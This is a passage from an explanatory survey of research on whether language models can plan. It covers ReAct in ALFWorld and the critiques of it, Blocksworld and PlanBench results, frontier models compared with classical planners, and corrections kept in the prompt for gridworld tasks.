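$$\text{score}(a)=p_{LM}(a\mid\text{instruction})\times p(\text{success}\mid a,\text{current state})$$

The first factor is the language model's score for the skill, and the second comes from a value function that estimates whether the skill would work from where the robot is. Suppose someone asks for a sponge while the robot faces an empty table. In this invented example, the language model gives 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "go to the counter", and the value function gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter.

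The second factor estimates only whether a skill will work now. In the kitchen with one mug, dropping the teabag in first is feasible, so the value function would not rule it out, even though the step ruins the tea. Only a low score from the language model could prevent it. The method also relies on a good deal of training outside the language model, because the robot has to learn its skills first.

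### ReAct: thoughts between the actions

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let the model revise a written plan as it learns about the room. They tested this method in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, with six types of task such as heating food or examining something under a lamp. A single game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert program more than 50 steps. The player learns what a cabinet contains only by going there, so it can't plan every step in advance.

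At each turn the model may write a command from the game's set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, or a thought, which is any text from the space of language $\mathcal{L}$. Its choices are therefore $\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L}$. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ leaves the game as it was, but it extends the context from $c_t$ to $c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat{a}_t)$ and can influence later actions that way. Here is an invented episode in this style, with simplified wording:

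| Line | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplied | Two solved episodes of the same type of task, including thoughts |
| 2 | Supplied | The room has a cabinet, a countertop and a drawer. Put a soap bottle in the drawer. |
| 3 | Model, thought | I need to find a soap bottle, take it and put it in the drawer. I'll check the cabinet, then the countertop. |
| 4 | Environment | OK. |
| 5 | Model, action | Go to the cabinet. |
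| 6 | Environment | The cabinet contains a cloth and a candle. |
| 7 | Model, action | Go to the countertop. |
| 8 | Environment | On the countertop are a mug and a soap bottle. |
| 9 | Model, action | Take the soap bottle. |
| 10 | Environment | You take the soap bottle. |
| 11 | Model, action | Put the soap bottle in the drawer. |
| 12 | Environment | Nothing happens. |
| 13 | Model, thought | I'm not at the drawer, and it may be closed. I need to go to it, open it, then put the soap bottle in. |
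| 14 | Environment | OK. |
| 15 | Model, action | Go to the drawer. |
| 16 | Environment | The drawer is closed. |
| 17 | Model, action | Open the drawer. |
| 18 | Environment | The drawer is open. It is empty. |
| 19 | Model, action | Put the soap bottle in the drawer. |
| 20 | Environment | You put the soap bottle in the drawer. |

Line 3 is a plan with three subgoals and a search order. When the cabinet turns out to have no soap bottle, the model can find the next place to look in its own earlier text. Line 12 is the game's standard reply to a command it can't carry out, with no reason given. In line 13 the model supplies a likely reason and replaces one step with three. The original plan remains in the context, so from then on the model has to follow the newer version rather than the original.

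The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a base model from Google. People wrote out three solved episodes for each type of task, and each prompt contained two episodes of the same type as the test task. The model solved 71% of 134 unseen games with the best of six such prompts, and 57% on average. With the same demonstrations but no thoughts, the best prompt reached 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert episodes for each task type, reached 37%. But on tasks that needed two objects, the best prompts with and without thoughts both scored 41%.

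PaLM had received no post-training, so these results support the stronger sense of "without fine-tuning", though the model was given two closely matched demonstrations. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions scored higher, at 78%. Yao and colleagues suggest that this training may be the reason, so its score is evidence only of what a model can do with frozen weights.

They also tried changing what the thoughts contained. In one variant, the thoughts in the demonstrations included only the goal and the current subgoal, and left out when a subgoal was complete, what came next and where an object was likely to be. The best score dropped to 53%. In a separate example, a person edited a failed run, deleting a false sentence from one thought and adding hints to another, and the model then changed course and finished the task. The edited text clearly guided the model's actions, but this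 was only one run, and the person had contributed part of the plan.

### The objection that the demonstrations do the work

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, proposed a simpler explanation. The prompt contains two solved episodes of the same type of task, which already show most of the answer, so a model could do well by imitating them, whatever its thoughts contain. The researchers tested this in ALFWorld by changing one feature of the demonstrations at a time. The models tended to copy the demonstrations' style closely, so each change also affected what they wrote during the test.

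The table shows success rates from the journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which added tests of prompts without thoughts. "Placebo" means that advice to take a deep breath and work step by step replaced the useful thoughts. In the last column, both demonstrations came from a different type of task.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo | Other task |
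|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

Writing thoughts between actions didn't reliably help. GPT-4 did far better without them, and all three OpenAI models did better when the demonstrations gave all their guidance at the start. Every model did very badly when the demonstrations came from another task. Even when the demonstrations showed how to put one object somewhere and the test only extended this to two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. After this model wrote a thought, its next action was invalid 40% of the time.

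Some models may have failed the tasks in the last column because they lacked the necessary command, rather than because they couldn't work out the order of steps. For the tasks of putting an object somewhere, the substitute demonstrations showed the player taking an object and examining it under a lamp, which doesn't require the command for putting something down. When Bhambri and colleagues gave one demonstration of each of the six task types, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 32% and Claude 3 Opus 50%, close to their usual results. The models evidently needed a relevant example, but including irrelevant ones did little harm.

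Claude 3 Opus's results don't fit the claim that the content of the thoughts barely matters. Its score dropped from 57% to 30% with placebo thoughts, a difference of 16 tasks out of 60, which is probably too large to be chance. Many smaller differences in the table could be chance, because a score based on 60 tasks has a margin of error of up to about 13 points either way. The GPT-3.5 models had 134 tasks each, so their scores are somewhat more precise.

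The closest thing to a reply is an experiment in the original ReAct paper, in which less informative thoughts lowered the best score from 71% to 53%. Bhambri and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiment on the same model, PaLM, because Google had withdrawn it. They tested chat and instruction-tuned models instead, so their results don't show whether thoughts helped the base model.

The placebo test is also limited because it removes the plan from the thoughts but leaves the actions in the demonstrations, which already show the order. If a model does equally well with placebo thoughts, its written plan was redundant for that task, but a plan could still be useful when no demonstration shows the order. The critics seem right that ReAct's scores are poor evidence that these models could plan an unfamiliar task, but they haven't shown that written plans have no effect.

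### To-do lists, plan files and tests of the plan itself

Developers kept using loops of thoughts, actions and observations with models newer than those in this dispute. Simhadri's *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, for instance, compares ways of improving ReAct-style agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, including sampling several answers and having the model correct itself. By 2025 and 2026, many coding agents also kept a plan outside the running text, in a to-do list or a file that the model could update as it finished each item. When a long job fills the context, the surrounding program may drop or summarise older text. This doesn't change the file, but the file can influence the model only after its contents are back in the context.

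To test whether such an agent follows its plan, researchers have to change only the plan, which is hard to do. *M-Plan* (2026), a planning system with a memory, shows why. The full system, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, succeeded on 52.8% of tasks written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Removing any module lowered the success rate. But one module refines plans and corrects flawed reasoning, so removing it changes the plan's text and also eliminates extra work by the model.

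*From Plan to Action* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a written plan guides a model's actions, because it changes single parts of the plan. It studies software agents that fix reported bugs by following a standard plan, whose phases include reproducing the bug and validating the fix. When the researchers deleted only the reproduction phase, two models followed the remaining phases almost perfectly and in the right order, but they reproduced bugs less consistently than when they had no plan at all. The models' own habit was to reproduce the bug, and the shortened plan partly overrode it, which shows that the text was guiding their actions.

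Following the plan more closely didn't always improve the results. Removing a phase could badly hurt performance if the model didn't tend to carry out that phase without being told to, and it seemed to disrupt both DeepSeek-R1's tool use and its problem-solving. Yet under some shortened plans, agents fixed bugs they had previously failed to fix. Because the experimenters wrote these plans, the results are evidence about executing plans rather than making them. A model may follow a user's instructions more faithfully than a list it wrote for itself.

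*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) studies mismatches between the plan an agent announces and what it then does, which it calls the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". It treats choosing an unsuitable plan as a separate failure. In its proposed system, the model first declares a kind of planning, such as sequential or hierarchical. A conventional program then sends the task to a matching executor, and a verifier checks whether the execution kept the declared structure. This may make agents more dependable, but it would also make success harder to interpret, because the program enforces part of the plan that the model might otherwise have ignored.

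*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) tests whether a model's own plan influences its activations. The researchers ask an agent for a multi-step plan before its second action and leave the plan in the context. They then replay the same actions and observations without the request or the plan, and compare the activations of the two versions at each later step. Before the plan appears, the activations agree to within $10^{-8}$, so replaying adds practically no difference.

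Any later difference could still have causes other than the plan's content. The version with the plan is longer, its tokens sit at different positions, and the conversation has an extra exchange. These changes would alter the activations even if the plan were nonsense, so *Plans Fade Fast* calls for controls with filler text of the same length, shuffled plans, paraphrases and plans with parts removed. The replay could also understate the plan's effect, because it reuses thoughts that the agent wrote after making the plan. Those thoughts may repeat parts of the plan, so the version without it can still contain some of its steps.

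## Blocksworld: planning from examples in the prompt, 2022 to 2026

Household plans are hard to judge because the web is full of similar ones and people accept almost any sensible version. Plans in Blocksworld, a toy problem that planning researchers have used for decades, are much easier to judge. A program can check every step, and an experimenter can generate thousands of arrangements that nobody has written about. The puzzle itself is very well known, though, which makes the results harder to interpret. Language models did badly in early tests, but by 2026 some were solving more Blocksworld problems than programs built for planning.

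### Blocks, PDDL and the verifier

Blocksworld has a table, some blocks and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block, then put it down on the table or stack it on another block. It can only take a block that has nothing on top.

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the possible actions. A problem file lists the blocks, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end. The "stack" action looks roughly like this:

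```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?ob ?under)
  :precondition (and (holding ?ob) (clear ?under))
  :effect (and (on ?ob ?under) (clear ?ob) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?ob)) (not (clear ?under))))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two blocks. The hand must be holding the first block, and the second must be clear, meaning that nothing is on it. Afterwards some facts become true and others stop being true. If $\text{pre}(a)$, $\text{add}(a)$ and $\text{del}(a)$ are the preconditions, added facts and deleted facts of an action $a$, then in a state $s$, which is a set of facts, the action leads to

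$$s'=\big(s\setminus\text{del}(a)\big)\cup\text{add}(a)\qquad\text{provided that }\text{pre}(a)\subseteq s$$

If a precondition is missing from $s$, the plan fails at that step. The usual verifier, VAL, checks the preconditions of each action in order, then checks that the final state contains every goal fact. A plan that passes is valid, and it is optimal if no valid plan is shorter.

Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, illustrate the domain with three blocks. At the start A is on B, while B and C are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on C and C on B. Six actions are enough:

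| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | The hand holds A, and B is clear |
| 2 | Put down A | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up C | The hand holds C |
| 4 | Stack C on B | C is on B |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on C | A is on C, which is on B |

Suppose a model's plan starts by moving C onto B. The first step, picking up C, is legal because C is clear and the hand is empty. VAL would reject the plan at the second step, stacking C on B, because that step requires (clear B) and A is still on B.

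A less obvious mistake is to stack A onto C right after unstacking it. This achieves half of the goal in two actions, but C is no longer clear, so the hand has to take A off again before it can pick C up. Each half of the goal is easy to achieve separately, but the hand has to move C before stacking A on it.

### PlanBench and the disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of problem into a test for language models. A typical prompt gives the rules in English, one solved problem and then a new one to solve. A program translates the model's answer back into PDDL for checking.

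One of their sample answers from GPT-4 shows how a valid plan can be suboptimal. The orange block had to go onto the red one, which was on a blue block. GPT-4 cleared the orange block, as it had to, but also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. Its plan took six actions instead of four but still counted as a success.

The main scores come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, which used 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-3 solved 6 after one example. GPT-4 solved 206 after one example and 210 with none, so the example made no measurable difference. An example that gave the state before and after every action raised the count only to 214. When the prompts were in PDDL instead of English, GPT-4 solved 75 with an example and 106 without.

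GPT-3 was a base model, so its 1% score is evidence against the idea that next-token pretraining plus a prompt is enough for planning. But the score comes from a 2020 model given a single demonstration.

The researchers then disguised the domain by replacing the names of actions and facts with either misleading English words or random strings. The rules stayed the same, so the problems were exactly as hard for a conventional planner. Given one example, GPT-4 solved 26 problems with misleading words and 12 with random strings, down from 206 with the original names. Without an example, it solved one problem with misleading words and none with random strings.

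This was the best early evidence that models were recalling text about stacking blocks instead of working from the stated rules. However, familiar names also make the problem easier to read. A reader who sees "stack" and "clear" can guess most of the rules and notice a misreading, but has to look up every condition when the names are random strings. A low score with disguised names therefore shows that the model depends on the meaning of the words, but not whether the words help it recall a plan or understand the problem.

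In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model without reasoning training, on 40 small Blocksworld problems with no demonstrations, replacing the ordinary names in stages. With the ordinary names, 67.5% of its plans were valid. This fell to 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, and the extra failures were badly written or illegal actions. With only 40 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, 40% is far better than GPT-4's near-total failure in 2023, and it's hard to attribute to familiar block-stacking vocabulary.

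### Help with planning without planning alone

Demonstrations with worked reasoning should help if a model fails because it loses track of the blocks. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), and worked reasoning did raise scores in Blocksworld. But according to the summary in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), the gains depended on narrow prompts written for a specific kind of problem. They also didn't carry over to problems larger than those in the demonstrations. The procedure for building a tower of four blocks also works for eight, so the models had apparently learned something less general than the procedure they were shown.

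Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University who co-authored all these early studies, concluded that LLMs can't plan but can help planning, and put this in the title of another 2024 paper. The reasoning rests on the distinction in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* between proposing steps and making sure they work together. Models have been trained on enough text to help propose steps. Making sure the steps work together requires searching through combinations, which the paper says models can't do.

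Some of the evidence that models can help with planning came from LPG, a planner that repairs faulty plans. LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from a model's plan than from an empty or random one. In other tests, models produced better plans after VAL reported the errors in their earlier attempts. Kambhampati's group uses the name LLM-Modulo for this kind of arrangement, in which a model proposes plans and a sound verifier decides which to accept.

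The "can't" half contains two claims. One is that a language model offers no guarantee, since it may return an invalid plan or miss one that exists. This remains true, and even the most favourable later studies check every plan with VAL. The other is about how often models succeed, so whether it holds depends on the models available at the time.

It's also unclear how much of the planning a verifier does. A program that only reports "B is not clear at step 2" hasn't chosen any step, unlike a person who keeps correcting the plan. A model that repairs its plan after such a message has done some planning, even if it needed the program to find the mistake.

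### Many demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

One solved problem may be too few. Bohnet and colleagues generated about 28,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, solved them optimally with a classical planner, and put up to several hundred solved problems in a prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of new problems after one demonstration and 48% after 40, but its score levelled off or fell with more. GPT-4 Turbo started close to zero and peaked at 43% with 200 demonstrations.

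GPT-4 Turbo started at zero, whereas GPT-4 solved a third of PlanBench's problems from one example. Most of this difference comes from the prompts. Bohnet and colleagues' demonstrations gave a PDDL problem and its plan without explaining the actions, so a model had to infer the rules or remember them. On PlanBench's English prompts, GPT-4 Turbo solved 49% of problems with three blocks, 32% with four and 23% with five. Much of its rise from zero to 43% may therefore come from working out the format and the rules, which PlanBench's prompts provide from the beginning. Wording also affected Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose results improved when the prompt asked for "plain text without formatting" instead of saying "My plan is as follows".

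The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemini 1.0 S, on optimal plans. In the table, all demonstrations and training problems have three to seven blocks. The scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro come from a separate comparison, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | How it learned | Solved, 3–7 blocks | Solved, 8–9 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 demonstration | 40.0% | 25.6% |
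| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70 demonstrations | 46.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 S | 1 demonstration | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 S | 70 demonstrations | 12.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 S | Fine-tuning | 96.3% | 81.6% |

The bottom two rows are the most informative because they use the same model. It reached 12% with seventy demonstrations in the prompt and 96% with fine-tuning. So a model of this size can produce correct plans for these problems, but the prompt was not enough to elicit them.

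The training set for this range had about 25,500 solved problems, more than 350 times as many as the prompt, so the results don't show that fine-tuning on examples works better than putting them in the prompt. A fair comparison would give both methods the same examples. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee success either. Earlier, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* had fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 problems, and that model solved only 20% of its test problems.

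The prompted models also had to write the plan without reasoning first. Because the arrangement of the blocks isn't written down after each move, the model has to reconstruct it from all the moves so far every time it predicts another action. The scores therefore measure how well the models plan when prompted without a chain of thought.

High accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model learned to plan in Blocksworld generally. When Bohnet and colleagues tested it on problems with 8 to 20 blocks, its accuracy dropped to 34%. Most of the illegal actions came near the beginning of the plan, so the drop can't be mainly due to longer plans giving more opportunities for mistakes. Fine-tuning directly on problems of this size raised the score to 67%. The first model had probably learned what a good plan looks like for a few blocks, which only partly overlaps with a method that works for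 any number of blocks.

One result was encouraging for in-context learning. On problems with eight or nine blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36% after 70 demonstrations with three to seven blocks, but 18% after 70 the same size as the test problems. If the model had only been copying from the most similar example, the larger demonstrations should have helped more. The clarity of the examples seems to have mattered more than how closely they matched the test problems in size, although all of them came from Blocksworld.

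### GPT-5 and Gemini against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models could not use tools and had one attempt per problem.

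For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 competition. Both are classical planners, programs that search through possible actions, and each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved, including results for two Gemini models that Corrêa and colleagues added in a revision.

| Planner or model | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, disguised | All domains (360) | All domains, disguised |
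|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 28 | 28 | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA over the eight domains combined but solved fewer Blocksworld problems, and it solved about a quarter fewer problems when random strings replaced the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both planners, and its score barely fell with the random names. Small gaps don't mean much, because each problem was attempted only once. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved more Blocksworld problems with the random names than with the original ones.

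These results address the objection that ReAct's demonstrations matched the task so closely that they gave away most of the answer. Here the prompt contained the problem's PDDL files, a checklist of common errors, and two solved problems from other domains. For Blocksworld, the solved problems involved a robot that carries balls between rooms and a parcel service. Their plans show the format but not how to rearrange 100 blocks.

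The models could still know Blocksworld from training. In the visible part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, Corrêa and colleagues found that the model regularly recognised the disguised domain from its structure. It also often used a well-known strategy of putting every block on the table, then building the goal towers from the bottom. This always gives a valid plan, because a block on the table with nothing on it can go anywhere, and it needs no search. A model that knows the strategy only has to carry it out correctly. Doing so for hundreds of steps is impressive, but it is a different achievement from working out the order of the moves.

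Some of the other domains are therefore better evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified four of them in its reasoning, including one about making sandwiches for children with allergies and one about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. Across those four, it solved 134 disguised problems and 141 with ordinary names, while Scorpion Maidu solved 129. Remembered plans probably can't explain this, though the models did especially well in domains where a plan repeats the same few actions, so that one good routine can produce much of the plan. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes but can't pull them back, a careless move can make the problem unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems there and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 to Scorpion Maidu's 21 in a domain where robots paint a floor under restrictions on how they move, so planners don't always do better when the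 order of actions matters.

The comparison does not account for efficiency. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran on far more expensive hardware and sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

All the successful models had received reasoning training, which Corrêa and colleagues think probably explains the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. So their results aren't evidence that pretraining alone was enough, and they don't show whether the later training created the ability or brought out one the models already had.

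### Gemini 3 Pro and the optimal plan

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's plans are as short as possible. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules in PDDL, one solved problem and a new problem. The solved problem had four blocks and a plan of six actions. The new problems ranged from fewer than 20 blocks to more than 10,000.

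To know the optimal length without searching for it, they restricted the problems. The goal is one new tower made from a set $\mathcal{T}$ of target blocks, and no two of these start in the same tower. If $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of $b$ at the start, the optimal cost is

$$C_{opt}=\sum_{b\in\mathcal{T}}2\cdot\text{depth}(b)+2\,(|\mathcal{T}|-1)$$

Each covering block takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Each target block then takes two more, except the lowest, which stays where it is. In one of their problems, 50 blocks form six towers and block 3 has to go onto block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the optimal plan has $2(7+3)+2=22$ actions.

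A model may have seen a great many Blocksworld plans in training, so Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as operations on a graph. The table becomes a root node $R$, the hand becomes a transfer node $T$ that can hold one item, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second sits on the first. In this notation, the three-block problem starts with $R\to B$, $B\to A$ and $R\to C$, and the goal is $B\to C$ and $C\to A$. Each action has an exact counterpart:

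| Blocksworld | Graph version |
|---|---|
| Unstack A from B | Detach node A from B |
| Put down A | Attach A to the root |
| Pick up C | Detach C from the root |
| Stack C on B | Attach node C to B |
| Pick up A | Detach A from the root |
| Stack A on C | Attach node A to C |

The result is a star-shaped graph, with the towers as arms around the root. Other researchers use such graphs to study where next-token training fails.

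The paper's headline claim is that models "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision". The detailed results in its appendix are more mixed. This table covers the ordinary Blocksworld version and adds up the four problem sets:

| Problem set | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, valid | Gemini 3 Pro, optimal | LAMA, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers: one target in a very tall tower | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
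| Harvest: one target in every tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest: two targets in every tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Grand Challenge: everything grows together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 174 | 61 | 43 | 24 |

35% of Gemini 3 Pro's plans were valid and 25% were optimal. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, but the counts in the appendix come to 33% and 36%. The main text's figure of 21% optimal plans for Harvest agrees with the appendix.

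The totals are low partly because the researchers kept enlarging the problems until the model failed, so it's more useful to look at where the failures start. In the Grand Challenge, Gemini 3 Pro solved the 15 smallest problems optimally, with plans of up to 422 actions, but only one of the 18 larger ones.

"Near-perfect" is a fair description of the results on High Towers and the Grand Challenge, where all 29 valid plans were optimal, but not of those on the Harvest sets, where 14 of 32 valid plans were optimal. One Harvest plan had 456 actions when 268 would have been enough. According to the main text, the model never gives a longer plan than necessary when it succeeds in that set, but the appendix contradicts this.

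Optimality is also a weaker sign of planning here than it sounds. Under the restrictions on the problems, a fixed routine is always optimal:

1. For each target, move the blocks above it to the table, one at a time.
2. Stack the targets in the order the goal gives, starting from the bottom.

The formula counts the actions in this routine. (It needs a small change for High Towers, where the listed plan lengths are all odd and the formula gives only even numbers. Perhaps the hand also has to lift the target at the end.) Following the routine without mistakes gives an optimal plan without comparing alternatives. A short program could do this for all of these problems except the interleaved ones.

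In the interleaved set, the shortest plan moves some targets directly onto the new tower as it uncovers them. To find it, a planner has to notice that the usual routine of putting them on the table first wastes actions. Gemini 3 Pro's valid plans on this set were typically 25 to 35% longer than optimal, and Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. It missed the optimal plan with eight and ten towers, where LAMA found it. But it did find optimal plans for 28 and 72 towers, so it didn't always use the longer method.

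The amount of reasoning is also consistent with the model following a routine. For successful plans, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per action, regardless of plan length. If it were trying out alternatives and discarding them, the number of tokens per action would probably rise on larger problems. Bohnet and colleagues interpret the steady rate as a sign that the model simulates the blocks step by step, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out that it repeatedly applies a pattern. They could read only summaries of the model's reasoning, in which it lists the blocks above a target and then removes them in turn.

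The task is still not trivial. The prompt lists the facts in random order, so finding the seven blocks on top of block 3 means connecting facts from scattered lines, and a single wrong connection ruins the plan. The model also had to supply the routine itself, since neither the rules nor the small demonstration states it. This experiment can't show whether the model remembered the routine or worked it out.

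The graph version was supposed to help with that. Gemini 3 Pro solved roughly as many problems in this form, solving 14 in High Towers, 13 in Harvest and 14 in the Grand Challenge, so its success evidently didn't depend on words like "block" and "table". The result is weaker evidence against a remembered method, because "root", "leaf" and "detach" are common programming terms, and a model that recognises Blocksworld when its words are replaced with random strings could also recognise it when it is described as a tree.

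The claim that the model outperforms classical planners also needs qualifying. LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, while the paper gives no running time for Gemini 3 Pro. With the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed, LAMA solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld problems, some of them very large. Those were different problems, so we can't tell how many more LAMA would have solved here with extra time. The other planner in the comparison, A* with LM-Cut, guarantees an optimal plan whenever it finishes, and the appendix lists only one success for it. Both are general planners, which have to discover the structure of each problem. Since the model may have already learned the routine for solving Blocksworld, the fairest comparison would be with a program that has that routine built in.

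### Problems with no solution, and mistakes that can't be undone

Some Blocksworld goals are impossible, such as having A on B and B on A at the same time. A planner that understands the problem should report this, but a routine for building towers always produces a plan. In October 2026 Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a test of 50 tasks in five domains, including ten impossible tasks. The models receive a description in English, and a hidden PDDL version is used to check whether each action is legal.

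The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. But the systems recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible ones. The researchers cite earlier work in which o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognised 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems.

In another test, the models acted one step at a time and could inspect the state before each action. An illegal action ended the attempt. The best score dropped to 40%, even though this setting is in principle no harder. An agent could read the task, write a complete plan and then carry it out within the limit on calls. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from an action whose preconditions weren't met.

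The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do. The choice of model made more difference than the prompting method. Asking for a chain of thought or a plan raised success by up to 20 points for three of the models, but none of the gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Elaborate methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt, with no clear benefit.

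## Gridworlds and slot machines: learning from feedback kept in the prompt

Most failures in the step-by-step tests of October 2026 came from illegal actions, although the models could read the rules. One remedy is to tell a model which action was wrong and keep the correction in its prompt for later problems. Kumar and Cohen (2026) tried this with frozen models on mazes, Sokoban and Blocksworld in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*. It worked well in the simplest task, but it relied on a program that had the right answers. Without such a program, a model has to learn by trial and error, and experiments with simulated slot machines suggest that earlier language models were bad at that.

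### One correction at a time

The simplest task is to cross an 8×8 grid. A wall with one doorway divides the grid into two rooms, and the agent moves one square at a time from a start in one room to a goal in the other. In this invented example, the start S is at (3, 4) and the goal G is at (7, 4), with the column given first:

```
8   . . . . # . . .
7   . . . . # . . .
6   . . . . . . . .
5   . . . . # . . .
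4   . . S . # . G .
3   . . . . # . . .
2   . . . . # . . .
1   . . . . # . . .
    1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
```

One shortest route takes eight moves: east once, north twice, east three times and south twice. DeepSeek V3, an open model that had already been through post-training, did very badly on problems like this, even with such a map in its prompt. Kumar and Cohen improved its results with the following procedure:

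1. The prompt looks like a Python program with the working parts removed. It describes functions such as `get_applicable_actions`, which should list the legal moves from a square, and shows a few complete example runs. The model writes out what the program would print, so it has to supply each function's answers itself.
2. A simulator follows the model's moves and stops at the first illegal one. It ignores any later mistakes, because they may only be consequences of having walked through a wall.
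3. An oracle, which here is a conventional program that knows the rules, gives the correct answer for the function call that went wrong.
4. The question and its correct answer go into the prompt as an example, under the description of that function. The model then tries more training problems with the longer prompt.

Suppose the model heads straight for G. It moves east to (4, 4), then east again into the wall. The second move is illegal, so the oracle lists the legal moves from (4, 4), and the prompt gains two lines:

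```
>>> get_applicable_actions((4, 4))
['move_north', 'move_south', 'move_west']
```

In the grid tasks, the oracle can also correct a legal move that wastes time. If the model had gone south from (4, 4), away from the doorway, the oracle could have added that the best move from there towards (7, 4) is north.

After the training problems, the prompt stays fixed, and the model gets one attempt at each of 100 test problems, with no help from the simulator or the oracle. In the table, a plan is valid if every move is legal, and successful if it also reaches the goal.

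| Prompt for DeepSeek V3 | Valid | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no demonstrations | 16% | 0% |
| 20,000 characters of retrieved solutions | 21% | 9% |
| ReAct-style thoughts and actions | 48% | 41% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 59% | 45% |
| Program format, no corrections | 40% | 33% |
| Program format, corrections from 60 problems | 89% | 89% |

The corrections took up about 2,000 characters. Kumar and Cohen also tried telling the ReAct-style planner about an error in its plan for the test problem and letting it try again. This raised its success rate only from 41% to 45%, so corrections from other problems helped far more than feedback on the test problem.

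### What the corrections teach

A solved route shows only moves that worked. If it turns north at (4, 4), a reader can't tell whether the way east was blocked or just longer, just as the examples Tokyo and Paris didn't show whether a prompt was about capitals or largest cities. The correction lists every legal move, and east isn't among them, so the reader can tell it was blocked. The correction also addresses a square where the model went wrong, while most of a full solution covers steps the model could already get right.

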